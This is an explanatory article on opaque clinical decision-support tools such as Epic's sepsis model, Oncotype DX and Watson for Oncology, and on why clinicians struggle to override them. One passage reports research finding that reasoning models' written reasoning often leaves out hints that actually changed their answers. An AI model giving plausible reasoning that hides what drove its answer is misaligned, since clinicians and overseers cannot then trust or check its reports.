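# Opaque clinical decision-support algorithms and the difficulty of overriding them

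## What does it mean to override a clinical algorithm?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information, warnings, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to watch for infection, mark suspicious areas on scans, rank cancer treatments and draft notes. Some tools are simple enough to check by hand, but many are opaque, meaning that the clinician cannot find out how the tool reached its output. The vendor may keep the method secret, the calculation may be too complex to follow, documentation may be missing, or the display may leave out the reasons. An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from what the tool's output recommends or what the protocol attached to that output requires.

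In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, did not feel free to override an alert she was sure was wrong. The alert indicated that a patient with leukaemia had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for fast treatment. Beebe had worked with cancer patients for fifteen years. The software had matched the patient's data to those of past patients with sepsis but gave no rationale, according to PJ Media's *Do You Trust AI With Your Health Care* (2023), which retells the Journal's story. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the report, Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once a patient was flagged, that she needed a physician's approval to do otherwise, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She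 drew the patient's blood, although the needle exposed him to infection and the test added to his costs. The result was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis, however, told the newspaper that its protocols, including the blood draw after a sepsis alert, were "recommended but not required", and that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician. The two sides disagree about whether Beebe had to draw the blood, but agree that if she doubted the alert, her next step was to call a doctor.

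Other nurses report rules like those Beebe described. Becker's Hospital Review also reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17 percent could override the algorithm, 31 percent could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns against such tools, and its respondents may not be typical.

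### Score, threshold, recommendation and rule

Four things linked the patient's data to the needle: a score, a threshold, a recommendation on a screen and a hospital rule. Different people set them, and a clinician may disagree with only one. Becker's Hospital Review does not name the software behind Beebe's alert, so the example here is the best-studied product of this kind, the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. By Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

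The score is the number the model computes. Epic's model produces one for each patient every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis. A clinician can disbelieve a score, but there is nothing to override unless the score leads to some further step.

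The threshold is the score above which the tool raises an alert or places a patient in a higher-risk group. With Epic's model, each health system chooses its own. Wong and colleagues worked out, for four American health systems, which threshold would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If each had adopted that cut-off, a score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon and none in Cleveland or Atlanta. (Each site had tuned the model to its own records, so a 30 does not mean quite the same thing everywhere.)

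A single threshold can also produce false alarms at very different rates among patients in the same hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged nearly a third of those over 69 and less than 1% of those under 34.

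A clinician who rejects the threshold accepts that the score is high but denies that a score this high should trigger any response in a patient like this one. Beebe's complaint that the algorithm was not taking the leukaemia into account can be read that way. Signs of sepsis such as fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count can resemble those of other conditions, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In cancer patients, the disease and the toxicity of its treatment overlap with infection and make alerts less specific, according to MDLinx's *AACR 2026*, a trade-press report that acknowledges there is little data on oncology. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the first version of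 Epic's model performed worse in hospitals with more oncology patients.

The recommendation is what the clinician sees, and its form depends on the kind of tool. CDS has five main outputs:

- a risk score, shown as a number or a colour;
- an alert, which interrupts the clinician or marks the record;
- a ranked list of treatments;
- an image finding, such as an outlined area on a scan;
- generated text, such as a draft note or an answer to a question about the record.

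Clinicians can reject some of these outputs without asking anyone: an oncologist may choose the third-ranked treatment, a radiologist may report an outlined area as harmless, and a doctor may strike a sentence from a draft note. A colour is harder to contradict because it conveys so little about what to do. CONCERN, an early warning system that computes risk from nurses' charting patterns, shows green, yellow or red. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a 35.6 percent lower risk of death in a randomised study of the system involving nearly 60,000 patients. The study excluded transplant and oncology units. The hospital later tried a chest-worn sensor called the BioButton on Beebe's floor. She told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. UC Davis dropped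 it after a pilot, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

The rule is the hospital's instruction about what staff must do after a flag. The same article describes a nurse who rejected a rule without needing to reject anything else. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told him to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. His objection did not depend on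 whether the woman had sepsis, so he would have had the same reason to refuse the order even if the model were perfectly accurate.

Rules vary widely in what they require staff to do. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He judges about half of these alerts to be false. A needless evaluation takes time that other patients need. A needless blood draw is more harmful when a patient's immune defences are weakened, and a needless litre of fluid can injure a patient with failing kidneys.

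This makes published override rates hard to interpret. MDLinx cites rates above 60 percent in some studies of decision support. Such a figure could describe very different behavior, such as clinicians closing a pop-up but then following its suggestion, or withholding a treatment that protocol required.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Whether overriding is wise depends in part on how often the alerts are right. Three easily confused measures describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

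Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second version silently, with no scores shown to staff, over 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of them. At the threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62 percent and specificity 87.6 percent. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded to whole people, their results come to this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
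| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the first column, where 20 of the 33 patients with sepsis set off an alert. Specificity comes from the second column, where 847 of the 967 patients without sepsis set off no alert. PPV comes from the top row, where 20 of the 140 patients with an alert had sepsis, or about one in seven (the unrounded figure is 14.5 percent).

The PPV is low despite a specificity near 88 percent because sepsis is uncommon. Twelve percent of the many patients without sepsis is far more people than 62 percent of the few who have it. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied show the same effect. MetroHealth had a higher specificity than Oregon (96 percent against 88 percent) but a lower PPV (20 percent against 26 percent), because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's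 PPV applies to its own patients, and a nurse cannot infer the PPV from a vendor's general claim about accuracy. In emergency departments alone, the published PPVs of sepsis alerts range from 5.8 to 54 percent, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*.

The table may also overstate the tool's accuracy. It counts each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score, while the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues instead followed scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on shift encounters. By that measure, PPV fell to about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

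Someone who dismissed all 140 alerts in the table without looking at a single patient would be right six times out of seven, but would miss 20 people with sepsis. One correct objection, such as the one Beebe's negative blood test supported, is therefore weak evidence that a clinician can tell false alerts from true ones.

### Two opposite errors

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Beebe's blood draw counts as overreliance if we look only at what she did, but she never believed the alert. Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice measure how often it persuades them, but her case shows that a person can follow wrong advice without being persuaded by it.

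Overreliance also includes taking the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. The 13 patients in the table who had sepsis but no alert are at risk if their clinicians wait for one. Hwang (2024), writing in National Nurses United's magazine, quotes a complaint about one unit's sepsis warning: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off."

Underreliance comes up less in nurses' accounts, but it can do more damage. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a reversal of the roles in Beebe's case. Nurses at Duke University Hospital relayed warnings from a system called Sepsis Watch to doctors, who were sometimes indifferent. A study of another sepsis system, TREWS, summarised by the American Medical Association, shows the possible harm. Among patients with sepsis, the median time to an antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter when a clinician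 confirmed the alert within three hours than when staff dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for severity, but doctors probably confirm fastest when a patient plainly looks septic, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the alert. Still, two hours matter in sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

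Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, so a hospital cannot use it to reduce both. In the data of Dutta and colleagues, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4 percent of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11.4 percent, or about 187 false alarms and 5 missed cases per 1,000 patients. A higher threshold, set to catch 60 percent of cases, had a PPV of 20 percent, or about 70 false alarms and 12 missed cases per 1,000. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and that depends on what the rule requires after an alert. Dutta and colleagues found that the model gave a net benefit only where false positives did little harm. A low threshold is easier to defend if a nurse must check the patient after an alert than if she must give fluids.

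A nurse who is free to override alerts faces the same trade-off. If she dismissed half of the 140 alerts at random, she would spare about 60 people a needless blood draw but miss about 10 who had sepsis. If she instead trusted alerts more in general, she would miss fewer cases of sepsis but order more needless blood draws. She can reduce both errors at once only if she can tell which alerts are wrong by examining the patient, the alert or both. Beebe could examine her patient but not the alert, so she could not check whether it was based on something she had missed or on the leukaemia she already knew about.

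## How do these tools produce their scores, and what can the clinician not see?

Beebe had no way to examine the alert, but the vendor's engineers probably knew which data went into the score, and the hospital's administrators may have been able to look up the formula. Information about a score gets lost at several points between the developers and the clinician, and those points vary by tool.

### From the patient's record to the screen

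Before developers can build a model, they have to decide what it will predict. No single test can confirm sepsis, so they need a stand-in that a computer can find in old records. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used hospital billing codes. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quotes Andrew Wong, who led an independent test of the model, as saying it was therefore "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". A nurse who reads "sepsis risk" on a screen cannot tell from those words that the model was trained on billing codes.

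The clinician may not know which vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs the model uses as inputs, or what the software does when one is missing. When the Mass General Brigham hospitals set up the second version of Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues matched each input on the vendor's list to its local equivalent. If the field for oxygen delivery was blank, they entered room air. That default is sensible because most patients are breathing room air, but if nobody has charted a patient's oxygen mask, her inputs will make her look healthier than she is. Other facts never reach the record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk.

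The model turns the inputs into a score. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Anyone with the list of weights can repeat the calculation. A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The effect of a fast heart rate can then depend on the patient's age, white cell count and a dozen other inputs. A neural network passes the data through layers that can contain millions of weights in total, and no single weight has a clinical meaning.

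Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the real risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20 percent will have the condition. Some scores, including Epic's, are not presented as calibrated probabilities, and a clinician who reads them as percentages will misjudge the patient's risk.

Finally, the software compares the score with the threshold and displays the result. If it shows only a red banner, the clinician cannot see how far the score is above the threshold or whether it has been rising all night.

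### Four causes of opacity

It is common to call all such tools black boxes, but this lumps together problems with different remedies.

Trade secrecy is the simplest reason clinicians cannot see how a score works, because the vendor knows the method but does not disclose it. The vendor could choose to disclose it at any time, or a contract or regulator could require it to.

Full disclosure would not remove the opacity that comes from mathematical complexity. A hospital could have access to every weight in a neural network and still be unable to explain why one patient scored higher than another. It could use a simpler model instead, or compute an approximate explanation of the complex model's scores afterwards. Approximate explanations have their own problems, discussed in a later section.

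Documentation is missing when nobody wrote down, or nobody published, what a user needs to know, including who the training patients were, how the developers defined the outcome, and how well the model performed in a hospital like the user's. The vendor may not be trying to hide this information. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) cites earlier research that found such gaps in the public information on approved medical AI products.

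The last cause is that the screen leaves out information that exists, often in the hospital's own computers. This is probably the easiest of the four causes to fix, but it can easily be mistaken for the others, because a nurse looking at an unexplained number cannot tell whether the explanation is secret, impossible to give, or visible to a colleague with a different login.

### Oncotype DX: a published formula and a bare number

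Oncotype DX is a laboratory test for early breast cancer, developed by Genomic Health and later acquired by Exact Sciences. Oncologists use it to decide whether a woman whose tumour responds to hormones needs chemotherapy as well as hormone therapy. The laboratory measures the activity of 21 genes in a sample of the tumour and returns a recurrence score from 0 to 100. The higher the score, the more likely the cancer is to come back elsewhere in the body.

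Nothing about the arithmetic is complex. *Computational approaches to support comparative analysis of multiparametric tests* describes it as a simple linear combination, and Paik and colleagues printed it in 2004, in *A Multigene Assay to Predict Recurrence of Tamoxifen-Treated, Node-Negative Breast Cancer*. Five of the genes serve only as a reference. The laboratory expresses the other 16 relative to them, on a scale from 0 to 15 where one extra unit means roughly twice as much RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. It then combines 13 of the 16 into four group scores:

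- HER2 group = 0.9 × GRB7 + 0.1 × HER2, raised to 8 if the result is lower
- Oestrogen group = (0.8 × ER + 1.2 × PGR + BCL2 + SCUBE2) / 4
- Proliferation group = (Survivin + Ki-67 + MYBL2 + Cyclin B1 + STK15) / 5, raised to 6.5 if the result is lower
- Invasion group = (Cathepsin L2 + Stromelysin 3) / 2

ER and PGR are the oestrogen and progesterone receptors. The proliferation genes are active in dividing cells. Three more genes, CD68, GSTM1 and BAG1, enter the score individually.

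Take an invented patient. Her GRB7 is 7 and her HER2 is 9, so the HER2 group comes to 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2, which the rule raises to 8. Her ER is 10, PGR 7.5, BCL2 9 and SCUBE2 10, so the oestrogen group is (8 + 9 + 9 + 10) / 4 = 9. Her five proliferation genes average 7 and her two invasion genes average 8. Each value then gets its weight:

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 group | 8.0 | +0.47 | +3.76 |
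| Oestrogen group | 9.0 | −0.34 | −3.06 |
| Proliferation group | 7.0 | +1.04 | +7.28 |
| Invasion group | 8.0 | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| CD68 | 8.0 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| GSTM1 | 6.0 | −0.08 | −0.48 |
| BAG1 | 8.0 | −0.07 | −0.56 |
| Unscaled score | | | 8.14 |

The last step stretches this onto the familiar scale: 20 × (8.14 − 6.7) = 28.8, which rounds to 29.

With the calculation laid out, a reader can see what drives it. If all five proliferation genes doubled their RNA, the score would rise by 21 points. A doubling in the whole oestrogen group would lower it by only 7. The rule that raises low HER2 groups to 8 also matters a great deal here. Without it she would have scored 21. (That would not be a truer score, since the published weight belongs to the adjusted value, but it shows how much can hang on a step that few oncologists have heard of.)

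The risk category for her score of 29 depends on the year, even though her tumour and the calculation are the same. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the first validation studies classified scores from 18 to 30 as intermediate. *Identifying the window of aggressive postpartum breast cancer*, a 2026 study, classifies any score above 25 as high risk.

Her oncologist would see almost none of this. The laboratory reports the recurrence score and separate values for three genes: ER, PR (the progesterone receptor again) and HER2. It doesn't report values for the other 13 cancer genes, including all five in the proliferation group, which has the largest weight. The HER2 value has no effect on this patient's score. Even a value of 15, the top of the scale, would bring her HER2 group score only to 7.8, which the rule would still raise to 8.

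A group of pathologists and a breast surgeon in Cologne tried to reproduce Oncotype DX scores from the published material. In *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility*, Schildgen, Warm and colleagues (2019) measured the same 21 genes in 32 patients with another company's kit and applied the published formula. Their scores bore no relation to the official ones. They also sent two of the tumours back to Genomic Health under new pseudonyms and with different patient histories, and the company returned the same scores as before, 4 and 28. The Cologne group's own scores for those two patients were 81 and 76.

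This small pilot used different chemistry, and many of the genes were close to the limit of what the kit could detect, so it is poor evidence that Oncotype's scores are wrong. The two retests suggest that the company's laboratory is very consistent. The study is more useful for showing what information outsiders need and cannot find. Schildgen and colleagues could not establish how much RNA the company uses, or whether the three gene values sent to doctors are the same quantities that go into the formula. The company's papers and patents are inconsistent about how to compare each gene with the reference genes, in some places subtracting the gene's value from the reference value and in others doing the reverse. The 2004 paper referred readers to a forthcoming article on how its statisticians had derived the formula, but the Cologne group never found that article.

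Even the printed rule for the last step contains a mistake. It sets the recurrence score to 0 only if the unscaled score is below 0, so unscaled scores from 0 up to 6.7 produce negative recurrence scores. A patient with an unscaled score of 5 would get −34. The company corrected the rule in one patent but printed the old version again in a later one.

Oncotype's opacity comes from missing documentation and from what the report leaves out. The test is still useful. In TAILORx, a large trial, women with mid-range scores who were assigned to hormone therapy alone did about as well as those assigned to hormone therapy plus chemotherapy, though women of 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25 got some benefit from chemotherapy. An oncologist can rely on that result without being able to recompute a score, but she cannot tell from a surprising score of 29 whether it came from fast-dividing cells,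 a weak oestrogen signal or a faulty reading of one gene.

### PREDICT Breast: a model anyone can open

PREDICT Breast addresses a similar question using information already in the patient's notes. Wishart and colleagues built it from the records of a cancer registry in the east of England and introduced it in 2010 in *PREDICT: a new UK prognostic model that predicts survival following surgery for invasive breast cancer*. It is free on a public website, where the clinician enters the woman's age, the tumour's size, grade and receptor status, how it was found, and the number of lymph nodes involved. The site returns her estimated chance of surviving five, ten or fifteen years, with and without each treatment.

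The model is a survival regression. It starts from a baseline risk of dying of breast cancer, which changes with the years since surgery, and multiplies it by a factor for each of the patient's characteristics. It then reduces the risk for each treatment by a proportion taken from large reviews of randomised trials. It separately calculates the risk of dying from other causes, which depends on age. The developers have published the equations and the code.

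An open tool lets a clinician see where its predictions may be wrong for a particular patient. PREDICT, for example, has no field for heart failure, and it estimates a patient's risk of death from other causes as that of an average woman her age. For a 70-year-old with heart failure, it will therefore overstate how much chemotherapy can extend her life. An oncologist who notices this can name the missing input and explain how it skews the estimate, and few colleagues would say she was ignoring the algorithm.

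### ArteraAI: a prognosis from the slide

Artera's prostate test is at the other extreme. After a pathologist has graded the biopsy under a microscope, the company scans the same slides, and a neural network converts the images into a long list of numerical features. Another part of the model combines these with the patient's age, his blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein), the pathologist's grades and the tumour's stage.

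Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials*, trained and tested this approach on 5,654 men from five radiotherapy trials. In men held out for testing, it ranked long-term outcomes better than the standard American risk groups, with a relative improvement of 9 to 15 percent depending on the outcome. The test reports a man's estimated risk of the cancer spreading or killing him within ten years.

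A second output predicts which men will benefit from drugs that suppress testosterone. Men who have radiotherapy often take these drugs, but the drugs cause hot flushes, fatigue and bone loss. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) developed the model and, in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, tested it on 1,594 men in a trial that had assigned the drugs at random. Among the third or so whom the model marked as likely to benefit, the drugs cut the risk of distant spread by about two-thirds. Among the rest, they made no clear difference. The researchers applied the model to old samples from a finished trial, so this is weaker evidence than a new trial in which the model guided treatment, but few prognostic tools have been tested as well.

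In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software for estimating long-term outcomes in men whose prostate cancer has not spread. The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for types of device with no approved predecessor.

The doctor can know all of this and still not know what in the slide produced the result. Disclosing the features would not help much, because they are patterns that the network extracted from images, and most have no name in pathology. Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them professionals in cancer care, and found that they did not regard a lack of explanation as a serious obstacle in image-based diagnosis. This makes sense for a tool that outlines a suspicious spot on a mammogram, since the radiologist can look at the spot. The finding is less reassuring for a prognosis, because a pathologist cannot see a ten-year risk in a slide.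 A urologist who doubts the result has to argue on other grounds, for instance that the biopsy missed the worst part of the tumour or that his patient is unlike the men in the trials.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology looked more transparent than any of these. The company developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries from the mid-2010s. It took details of a patient's cancer and returned a list of treatments marked green for recommended, amber for worth considering or red for not recommended, with links to published studies.

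In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that the software's rankings came from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Much of that training used synthetic cases, which the doctors had made up to represent typical patients. The recommendations therefore reflected how one wealthy American hospital preferred to treat cancer. The software displayed real studies to support its rankings, so doctors using it could easily assume that the rankings came from those studies instead of the training.

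Most published evaluations measured concordance, the share of cases in which the software agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared Watson with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, in Bengaluru. The board's choice was among Watson's green or amber options in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement in other countries and for other cancers was often much lower. A hospital learns little it can use from finding that it nearly always agrees with Watson. If they disagree, it does not know which of them is right, or whether the difference only reflects which drugs are available locally.

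In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a hypothetical lung cancer patient was already bleeding, and the software suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Nobody has shown that the advice harmed a real patient. IBM later stopped selling the product, and in 2022 it sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health to an investment firm.

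Watson is no longer in use, but the same kind of opacity persists. A tool that displays many reasons for its answer can obscure where the answer came from as much as one that shows only a number, and users may be less likely to notice.

### Language models at the tumour board

Current systems built on large language models also produce reasons, and far more fluently. In cancer care in 2026, they mostly prepare information for the people who make the decisions. Microsoft has released a set of cooperating programs that assemble a patient's history, scans, staging and possible trials for a tumour board. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. A physician there, quoted in Scientific American, credited it with finding a crucial piece of information in a cancer patient's file that helped a team including six pathologists settle the diagnosis.

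An answer like that one is easy to check, because a doctor can open the document the software points to. A treatment recommendation is harder to check. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 access to tools for reading scans and slides, a database of cancer mutations and a collection of guidelines. On 20 realistic cases, the system reached correct conclusions 91 percent of the time and cited the guidelines accurately about 75 percent of the time. GPT-4 was already old by then, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, the gap between the two figures means that some correct conclusions came with inaccurate citations.

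Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This reasoning is generated text, like the answer itself, and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. A clinician can look up a citation, but researchers have to run tests to find out whether the reasoning and the answer match. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In the other cases, the models gave a plausible argument that left out the hint.

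Those were not medical cases, and both models have since been replaced, so the percentages should not be applied to a tumour board in 2026. The weakness those cases exposed still matters there, because a patient's file is full of hints. If a referring doctor has written "probably recurrence" in a letter, that phrase could sway the recommendation even though the written reasoning mentions only the scan. The oncologist should check each step of the reasoning against the record, but even if every step is sound, the software may have reached its recommendation another way.

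### The Epic Sepsis Model

Independent researchers have tested Epic's sepsis model more than most hospital algorithms, and it shows how the reasons a tool is opaque can change when the vendor improves it.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, developed on 405,000 patient encounters according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory values and, as Wong and colleagues (2026) note, antibiotics. A clinician with the list of weights could in principle have calculated a score by hand, as with Oncotype.

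It is disputed whether the list of inputs was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers who first tested the model independently complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators could see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find the model's accuracy figures on a website for users. These accounts can both be true, because administrators had access to the formula that outside scientists lacked. A nurse does not have an administrator's login, so the inputs were hidden from her because the display did not show them.

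Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, carried out that first test at the University of Michigan's hospital. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63.

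At the hospital's chosen threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. The model raised no alert for the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33 percent.

An alert's main value to a clinician is in identifying sepsis that the clinician has not already recognized. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all the sepsis cases. It failed to flag another 1,709, of whom 60 percent got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves about 680 patients whom the model missed and doctors were slow to treat. The model therefore caught roughly one in five of the patients whose doctors had not treated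 them in time, though reports on the study sometimes gave this share as 7 percent. It took nearly 7,000 alerts to catch them.

Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician who co-wrote a commentary on the study, described the alerts on a podcast. One of his patients had a lung disease that made him short of breath and raised his heart rate. According to MedCity News, the record system flagged the man as possibly septic two or three times a day. The model was responding to the symptoms of his lung disease, but the alert did not show this, so the staff had to work out each time whether anything new had triggered it.

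Epic's two main objections were that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that a threshold of 6 was low, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". A higher threshold, it said, would suit doctors and nurses on the wards and produce fewer false alarms. The second point is fair, but the AUC covers every possible threshold, so no choice of threshold can explain 0.63. A hospital could not have tuned much else either, since Dutta and colleagues describe the weights in this version as static. Epic also pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, where the model did better than the warning score already in use. That comparison may well be right, but a model can do better than a poor warning score and still perform poorly.

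The better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A hospital that read only the AUC in Epic's documents would not have known that it depended partly on how Epic defined sepsis.

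University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the model's predictions were no better than a coin toss when researchers restricted it to data from before a patient's doctors had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record and raise the score. The alert that follows therefore largely reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who didn't know that antibiotics were among the inputs would have no reason to discount the alert and would take it as confirmation.

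### The second version

Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed several of these faults. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, let each hospital refit it to local records, and replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic started from 900 candidate variables and that the finished model has 66 features. Dutta and colleagues say that the features draw on data ranging from age and laboratory results to nursing assessments and drugs given, and that customers can get full details of the model's development.

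The new version is more accurate, but nobody can work through its model by hand. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions at four health systems, and the second did better on every measure at every site. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, its PPV was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent. An administrator could in principle have printed the first version's weights for staff to see, but the second has no such list. Clinicians' difficulty in seeing how the score is produced now comes largely from the model's complexity rather than from weights that weren't displayed. For most hospitals, the greater accuracy was probably worth the added complexity.

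The published AUCs need careful reading because evaluators, as with PPV, calculate some per hospital stay and others per score.

| Evaluation | Hospital stays or visits | Fitted to local records? | AUC per stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
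| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The per-score figures are lower everywhere. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method based on stays overstates the model's performance. It counts only the hours just before onset for patients with sepsis, but the whole stay for everyone else, which is usually short and so offers few chances for a false alarm. Their own figure of 0.62 is unusually low, probably in part because they used the model without local fitting. They also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which may be a harder test than pooling all the scores.

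A high overall AUC can also hide weak performance in the patients who matter most. In more than two-thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of those patients were plainly not septic, and ranking them low raises a model's AUC. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94 by the criteria that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 by those that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance.

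The evidence so far suggests that the second version relies less than the first on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop when they cut off the data at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they cut it off at the first lactate order. So the model can give some warning before a doctor acts, but some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably still comes from the tests that doctors order.

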